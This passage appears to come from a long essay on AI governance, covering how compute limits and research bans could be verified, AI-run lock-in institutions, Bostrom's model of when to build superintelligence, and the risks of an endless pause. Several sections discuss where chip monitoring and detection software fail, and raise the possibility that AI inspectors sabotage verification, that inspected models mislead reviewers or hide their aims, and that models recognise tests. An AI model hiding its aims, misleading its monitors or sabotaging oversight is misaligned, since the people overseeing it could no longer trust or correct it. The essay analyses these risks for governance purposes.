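| Finding chips that people already own | Upkeep for large sites; no reliable method for very small ones | A change in how many chips dangerous work takes |
| Telling training from other uses | Invention, unless the chips are switched off | Monitoring devices that withstand serious attacks |
| Detecting banned research | Mostly upkeep while people do the research | AI systems that can do it alone |
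| Keeping up with new methods | Upkeep for small refinements, invention for large changes | A new approach to AI |

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production wherever tracking failed. Tracking new chips gets only a little harder as the permitted number of unmonitored chips falls. A secret factory for advanced chips would currently be too large and complex to build.

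Chips sold before an agreement are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking for large sites in public sources, so governments with legal powers and spies should do better. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to an owner would fill 450 sites of 10,000 chips each, or about 280,000 clusters of 16, the largest that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

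Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden chips. More research may not help much, because a few chips in a back room give off little that anyone could detect from outside. However, if inspectors track every new chip, nobody can add to the hidden stock. Scher and colleagues say AI chips usually last only a few years, though owners might run old chips longer if they couldn't replace them. After one large search, the problem would then shrink, as long as small clusters didn't become dangerous faster than the hidden chips wore out.

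### Seeing what a chip is doing

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, because the draft agreement lets people run existing models but not train much better ones. Nuclear inspectors can test samples for traces of enriched uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones.

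Some indirect methods can rule out or detect training. With the algorithms of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so slow network cables could rule out training. Software can also recognise training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to fool it.

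Even 95% accuracy would leave inspectors with a lot of work. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 jobs are forbidden training, and the software misclassifies 5% of forbidden jobs and 5% of permitted ones. It would flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be real violations.

With on-chip verification, the chip would keep a protected record of its activity, or count its operations and stop at a licensed limit. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they offer little protection against tampering by the chip's owner. One proposed design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which lets the chip work only while it has a valid licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure and routes everything that enters or leaves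 the chip through it.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from speculative to ready for use. He puts on-chip metering on the second-lowest step, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have the feature, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Scher and colleagues estimate 2 to 5 years for development and think that adding the feature to existing chips might take only 1 or 2 more if inspectors already track those chips. Both development estimates come from work by Onni Aarne and colleagues, so their similarity is only weak evidence that they are right.

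Inspectors could also attach their own devices to the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

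The last three layers rely on people, so states could start them with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Work on these layers is still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports experiments on checking an operator's claims by measuring electric current. The experiments used an Nvidia H200 chip fitted with sensors. A method that works on that chip still has to work in a data centre with 100,000 chips and an uncooperative owner.

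A regime doesn't need these inventions if it gives up using the chips. Under the draft agreement, operators must switch off any hardware that inspectors can't verify, and inspectors then need only confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even if every cleverer method fails. So upkeep alone could in principle enforce a compute limit on known chips. Better monitoring is meant to let people keep using the chips, which would also make countries more willing to join.

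### Checking for forbidden research

Research is harder to inspect than hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could verify that nobody is doing research an agreement has banned, especially inside the countries that signed it. He lists 28 possible verification mechanisms but leaves open which research to ban.

| Target | Number | Already familiar | Weak or unfinished |
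|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering | Lie detectors |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, signed statements from staff | AI review of code, tests for unexplained gains in capability |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Filters that companies already apply to their own models' work | Proof of what data trained a model, chips that run only approved models |
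| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Secrecy laws like those for nuclear weapon designs | Ways to rule out that a model can do AI research |

Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense, but they could still give other countries more confidence. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. Both are well established. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

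Familiar tools can still be weak. Scher thinks signed statements that no banned work is under way would be cheap, but useless against a highly competent violator. A sudden rise in a model's abilities could only prompt an investigation, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a given amount of training will make a model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

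As long as people do the research, the researchers are the easiest part of it to watch, because few people have the skills and they eventually need many chips to test their ideas at scale. Inspectors could check training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would stop a secret project from using the largest data centres.

Early experiments are much harder to detect. Scher cites his colleague Barnett's estimate that researchers used less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

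A research ban could work without stopping everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a cut to 10% would slow a threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency to about 12% a year, well below the 26% at which a fixed cap would last about 20 years by the earlier measure. But progress would probably fall by less than effort, since the remaining researchers could try the most promising ideas first.

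### Banning research that would blind the inspectors

Chain-of-thought monitoring depended on properties of one generation of models and weakened when those properties changed. Chip inspection also depends on the state of technology. It works because dangerous training takes many specialised chips, usually close together, and because only a few factories can make them.

To protect verification, the draft agreement restricts work on distributed training and better chips, and it could extend the ban to consumer hardware that trains AI well. Otherwise, inspectors might need a new method after every important advance. The restrictions should keep existing methods working for longer, so inspectors would still have to maintain those methods but would need to invent fewer new ones. An AI company can't protect its safety methods this way while it keeps releasing more capable models, because it wants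 the same advances that make those methods obsolete.

Governments would have to enforce the ban on research, and they have weaker tools for that than for counting chips. Useful knowledge is also hard to keep from spreading. The United States classified encryption as a munition until 1996, but by then researchers had published strong methods and businesses wanted to use them.

Even in MIRI's design, some technical work never stops. The agreement's technical body has to lead research on better ways of monitoring chips. It also keeps the list of techniques that developers may use in larger training runs. Experts would have to judge each proposed addition, which is routine for a small variation on a known method. But experience with the existing inspections would not prepare an agency for a different approach to AI that needed few specialised chips. If someone found one, Scher and colleagues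 expect that countries would have to change the agreement and that enforcement could become much harder.

Some of this work also has to begin long before anyone needs it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that parts of the work need substantial "serial time", meaning that one step has to finish before the next can begin. A government that waits for a crisis can't run those steps in parallel, even if it hires more engineers.

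### AI as the inspector

Scher puts AI review of code at the top of his list for declared organisations. An AI system would read their code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only apparent violations, so foreign inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Automation would also help if AI systems come to do most AI research, as Scher thinks likely, because they would produce more than people could read.

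Using AI inspectors would mean relying on AI to enforce a regime that people built because they didn't trust advanced AI. The inspectors would have to be competent and hard to trick, and they must not try to sabotage the verification. Nobody can guarantee that last requirement without some progress on alignment.

But it is much easier to trust a code reviewer than a superintelligence. The reviewer could be an older model with one narrow task and no internet access. Officials could plant violations to see whether it found them, and the United States and China could each run their own reviewer and compare results. A halt would help too, because a reviewer that had passed thorough tests would not soon face more capable models. The arrangement is riskier if the halt comes late, because the models under inspection may already be able to mislead the reviewer and the people who check its work.

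Christiano's singleton-lite, the agency with exclusive control of powerful technology, raises the same problem. He thought fairly simple AI could do most of the monitoring, even if the surveillance were intrusive, but he doubted that the agency could stay stable without progress on alignment. He didn't explain why in that exchange, but one likely reason is that the agency would own all the most powerful computers and be tempted to run advanced AI on them. If that AI was untrustworthy, the danger would come from inside the agency.

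### Institutions that might last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that if people did solve alignment, an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that such an institution would be possible, not that it is likely. One example they give of a goal is a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

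They argue that such an institution could solve three problems.

1. **Remembering the goal.** A written rule can't settle every new case, and the people who wrote it die. An AI system that had learned the founders' intentions in detail could keep answering questions about them. The institution could store copies in many places and use error correction to prevent the data from decaying.
2. **Sticking to it.** AI systems might change their values as they learn. When a difficult case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority.
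3. **Surviving opposition.** The institution would need military and economic dominance. The world's major powers could agree to give it that, and it could then prevent anyone from building a rival.

A majority vote among copies of an AI system greatly reduces random mistakes. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of judging a case wrongly, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million cases. But voting doesn't help with a flaw that every copy shares. If the original system misunderstood its founders or was hiding other aims, the copies would all agree on the wrong answer. Voting can therefore make an aligned system more reliable, but it can't replace the work of aligning it.

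States have fallen because of invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that changed people's values, and rebellions that soldiers joined or allowed. Finnveden and his co-authors think that AI could remove or greatly weaken all these causes, since an AI system need not age and an aligned one would not join a coup. If they are right, the median lifespan of national constitutions, about 19 years, would be weak evidence of how long an institution run by AI would last.

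The same technology might also help rivals who don't trust each other's future governments. Two countries could jointly design AI systems that embodied a compromise between them, then give those systems the means to enforce it. A later president who wanted to break the agreement would be unable to. Two nuclear powers would have to hand over far more than any arms treaty has required.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain about alignment and preventing changes in values than about the rest of their argument. They suspect that people could solve alignment adequately with enough time and effort, but they don't claim that anyone will. A regime that exists because alignment is unsolved can't rely on aligned AI to make it near-permanent, at least at first. It might get there in stages. They point out that an institution could start with enough stability for a few decades and add more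 later. Human inspectors would have to keep the controls working until researchers had produced AI that could safely take over their work.

### Why verification may still be the easier problem

Verification is probably an easier technical problem than aligning a superintelligence. Engineers understand chips because engineers designed them, but nobody designed the inner workings of a large AI model in the same way. Those trying to evade verification are people with limited money and time. Testers can also attack a monitoring device before anyone relies on it, and a broken device is not in itself a catastrophe. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious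 effort.

The layers can also back each other up. In the design by Baker and colleagues, any one of the six could verify compliance alone if fully developed. Suppose each of the three technical layers has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then about 88%. If safety instead depends on five successive technical fixes all working, each with the same independent chance, the chance of success is about 3%. The real difference would be smaller, because the same discovery could defeat several layers at once, and a meter on a known chip can't find a hidden chip.

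The number of inventions also depends on how much AI changes. If chips and training methods stayed much as they are, engineers could design a good monitoring device once, and inspectors could use it for decades. If both kept changing, engineers would have to redesign and retest the device for each new generation of chips. Verification would then need its own stream of technical fixes, though probably easier ones.

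### Replacing, shifting or depending on technical work

Governance can replace most technical work if a regime forbids whatever it can't check. For that to work, dangerous AI must still require clusters large enough to find, people must do most of the enforcing, and countries must accept leaving many chips idle. An early, strict halt comes closest to meeting these conditions.

Most governments would want to keep using their chips. If they do, governance shifts much of the technical work from alignment to security engineering, such as building meters, network taps and sealed enclosures. This looks like a good trade, since security problems are better defined and engineers can test their solutions. How long the work continues depends largely on whether the limits on research hold.

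The controls will depend on alignment once AI systems can do frontier research without people. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, not a team of experts who might talk to a journalist or an inspector. Whistleblowers and interviews, the most mature tools, would lose much of their value, and inspectors would probably need trustworthy AI to keep up. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect.

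## What would it cost if the controls did last?

Controls that are hard to remove would be hard to remove even if they turned out to be mistaken. MIRI's draft agreement lets countries keep their AI chips if the chips are monitored, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country breaking the agreement might therefore build dangerous AI quickly. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But every other country would face the same delay, even if the danger turned out to be exaggerated or researchers solved alignment early.

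Legal protections have the same drawback. A treaty with no end date, a veto for each major power, and a profession of auditors who depend on the rules would all help preserve a control whether or not it was still needed. An AI-run institution that never changed its goals would be the extreme case.

### When to build superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and the paper assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and most disease.

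In his basic model, people have 40 years left to live on average, so their annual risk of death is 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch of superintelligence, it falls to about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as the risk of failure is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

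The choice becomes more interesting when waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose the chance of failure starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r* (a fall of 10% a year means an *r* of about 0.105). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to some example values.

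| Chance of failure today | Falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 30 years | 16 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |
| **Risk at which waiting stops paying** | 54% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

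Long waits are worthwhile only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk falls fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

The bottom row shows why the speed of progress usually matters more than the starting risk. People should stop waiting when the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which doesn't include *p*₀. The starting risk only affects how long it takes to reach that level. If the risk halves every year, raising the starting risk from 50% to 99% adds one year to the wait. With a starting risk of 50%, slowing the fall from 50% to 10% a year adds more than five years. This is only a rough rule, because in the slowest column the starting risk determines whether people should launch at once or wait 20 years.

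Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% annually. With a starting risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries people might gain are worth less to them. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and when Bostrom allows for this caution, the wait lengthens somewhat.

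The most important refinement for governance concerns when to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study it directly. They might make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then slow down. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing for months, or at most a few years, before full deployment. MIRI wants governments to halt development before anyone has trained such a system. Bostrom's order is better only if developers can keep the finished system contained and secure while they study it. Their record in 2026 makes that hard to take for granted.

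Bostrom himself apparently replied to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, though it might form part of a better one. The critic expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom already reads it as a case for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

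### A lower death rate, and people not yet born

Carlsmith accepts the structure of the argument but thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both those deaths and that risk, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that would be quite easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

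The two death rates differ because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time. Most people alive today are fairly young, so few of them will die in the next five years and many more will die in the 2060s. So Carlsmith's rate is better for judging a short delay, but it undercounts the deaths during a long one, and the error grows with the length of the delay.

The next table applies Bostrom's formula to different background risks, with a 50% starting risk from AI. The rows for civilisation assume that superintelligence would remove all other existential risk. They are illustrative, and neither author calculated them.

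| Whose survival counts, and the yearly risk while waiting | Best wait if AI risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 2.5% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People now alive, 0.75% | 20 years | 5.7 years |
| Civilisation, 0.1% | 38 years | 8.4 years |
| Civilisation, 1% | 17 years | 5.1 years |

Counting future generations makes a much longer delay worthwhile. If the aim is for civilisation to survive and flourish for a very long time, arriving a few decades late is a small loss compared with never arriving. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on this view if they lowered existential risk. He originally meant to include this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but a note introducing the paper says he left it for future work that might never get done. Carlsmith considers leaving out future people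 a glaring moral omission.

The moral disagreement matters much less when safety research is fast. If AI risk halves every year, the recommended wait is between four and nine years in all four rows. If it falls by only 10% a year, the range is 9 to 38 years. The longest waits also depend on research improving at the same rate for decades and on the control holding throughout, and no one can count on either.

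Even on the view most favourable to delay, waiting for near-certainty would be a mistake. Once AI risk is down to about 1% and falling by a tenth of its value each year, another year of delay reduces it by only 0.1 percentage points, no more than the risk assumed from everything else over that year. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which also looks at humanity as a whole, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational. Carlsmith therefore objects to demands for formal proof of safety, or for a pause set without regard to how fast the risk is falling.

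The last row shows what happens if the world becomes more dangerous during the delay. If existing AI models made engineered pandemics easier, for example, and the background risk rose tenfold to 1% a year, the best wait would fall from 38 years to 17. Waiting would do less harm if superintelligence reduced other risks by a smaller amount, and Carlsmith expects that the first years after its arrival could still be dangerous.

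Medical progress has the opposite effect. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. For people now alive, waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. A regime that allowed medical AI but banned more general systems could therefore reduce the harm caused by the delay.

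### A pause with no end

These calculations assume that people can end the delay when it stops being worthwhile. One opponent of long pauses doubted this in 2023, and guessed that there was a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Such restrictions could arise in three ways:

- **A permanent ban from the start.** Governments might fear AI in the way they fear human cloning, and forbid it outright.
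- **A temporary pause that governments extend.** After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. That summer it decided to close all its reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023.
- **Rules too strict to satisfy.** New reactors remained legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990, partly because safety requirements kept growing.

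A pause on AI might be especially hard to lift because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. If an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, a demand for proof might go unmet for decades. As chips and methods accumulated, restarting would look more dangerous each year, so caution could justify one extension after another. Workers who feared for their jobs might also defend the pause long after the original reason for it was gone.

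Bostrom adds a psychological reason why delay might continue. A swimmer may firmly intend to enter cold water and still decide at every moment to wait a little longer. People deciding when to build superintelligence could keep postponing it in the same way without anyone being irrational. If those in charge are never very old or very ill, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and by then their successors will have their own reasons to wait.

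Competition normally prevents this kind of procrastination. A leading developer that pauses alone has to resume when a rival catches up, so Bostrom considers its pause relatively unlikely to become permanent. A government moratorium carries more of that risk. A tightly enforced international ban best protects the world from a race, but it carries the most risk of becoming permanent because development can't continue elsewhere and create pressure to end the ban.

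Some technology pauses end, as the gene-splicing moratorium and the first gain-of-function pause did. An endless pause on AI is less likely than an endless ban on cloning, because whoever restarted AI development would gain much more. A delay of more than ten years wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since several of the cases above support one. The danger is that nobody would have both the authority and a reason to end the delay once it became a mistake.

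### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

A lasting control also needs lasting enforcement, and Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. The danger grows as AI gets cheaper to train, because inspectors might eventually have to watch home computers as well as data centres. Carlsmith thinks we would need surveillance far more frightening than chip monitoring to be highly confident of finding every secret research project. People could get used to that surveillance and keep it after the pause ends.

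The enforcers' power is a further worry. MIRI's draft agreement allows members to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or use military force to stop the development of superintelligence, including in countries that never joined. They must treat force as a last resort and may not use it to take territory or change a government. An Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but its first members are the United States and China, the countries most likely to have carried it out. Inspectors also need the Council's consensus to make a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so either country could apparently block such a visit to its own sites, while a smaller country could not.

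Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the agreement, but argue that an uncontrolled race is much more likely to lead to tyranny. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. A halt would give societies time to decide who should govern that technology. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. Shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit further abuse.

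This reply is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence to obey its builders, since those builders would then have enormous power. It is less persuasive if they would lose control, as MIRI expects, because they would not gain that power. The case for a halt would then depend on preventing extinction, and people would have to accept any added risk of tyranny in exchange. The reply is also stronger for the early years of a regime than for the later ones, because watching a few thousand data centres may well threaten freedom less than an unregulated race would, but watching every home computer might not.

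Carlsmith shares the worry about default AI development but doesn't assume that restraint would always spread power more widely. He is most concerned about plans in which a single project builds the most advanced AI, or in which one country uses military dominance to restrain everyone else. Restraint could also make democracies lose their lead and help an authoritarian rival gain a lasting advantage. He thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

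### Keeping a control correctable

The simplest safeguard is a fixed review date. Its effect depends mainly on what happens when the people in charge can't agree.

Suppose two governments review a control after 5, 10 and 15 years, each judging independently. At any given review, each government has a 90% chance of wanting to keep the control if it is still necessary, and a 50% chance if it has become a mistake.

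| What happens at each review | Chance that a necessary control lasts 20 years | Chance that a mistaken one does |
|---|---|---|
| It expires unless both governments renew it | 53% | 2% |
| It continues unless both agree to lift it | 97% | 42% |
| It continues by default at the first two reviews, but expires by default at the third | 79% | 14% |

No default makes a control both reliable and easy to exit. The third option is a reasonable compromise if the danger is clearest at the start and researchers are likely to know more after 15 years.

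Review dates have had varied results in practice. The US ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. But in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that had been due to expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, though they still hold regular reviews.

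An expiry date also lets either government demand concessions in exchange for signing a renewal. Developers can stockpile chips before the date, which would make the restart more sudden. Carlsmith mentions expiry clauses as one way to prevent entrenchment, along with dividing oversight among several independent bodies.

**Lifting conditions** link the end of a control to evidence instead of a date. Scher and colleagues suggest four:

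- a strong alignment field with a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

They leave the details open and add that world leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Each extra condition makes a stall more likely. If each of the four conditions has an independent 80% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all of them is 41%.

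The second condition leaves the most room for dispute, because someone has to decide which experts count towards a consensus. A government that wanted to resume could appoint optimists, and one that benefited from the halt could appoint people whom no evidence would satisfy. The evidence will also be incomplete, because researchers can test their methods on existing models during a halt but can't show that they work on a superintelligence until somebody builds one. The last condition could give whoever ran the single approved project the concentrated power that the halt was supposed to prevent.

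**Approval at each capability level**, the basis of staged restraint, replaces a single decision about whether to restart with a series of smaller ones. Bostrom's model supports this approach. When he adds safety tests, launching early if systems keep passing and waiting longer if they fail does better than any fixed launch date.

The tests in his model are crude, however. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes a given test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80%. Officials could spot a very dangerous system fairly quickly but would struggle to tell whether another year had halved the risk of a fairly safe one. They would need to know this to judge whether waiting was still worthwhile.

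Within one country, an independent agency could make these decisions. Its officials would have a strong reason to keep asking for another test, because the public would blame them if a step they approved led to disaster but would rarely notice the people who died waiting for a cure. A legislature could require the agency to publish an estimate of the harm from delay with each refusal, and could let applicants appeal. Ministers might still press the agency to approve a favoured company or a military project. Rival countries have no neutral agency to decide for them, so either side could withhold approval to stop the other from gaining a lead, even when both privately believed the next step was safe enough.
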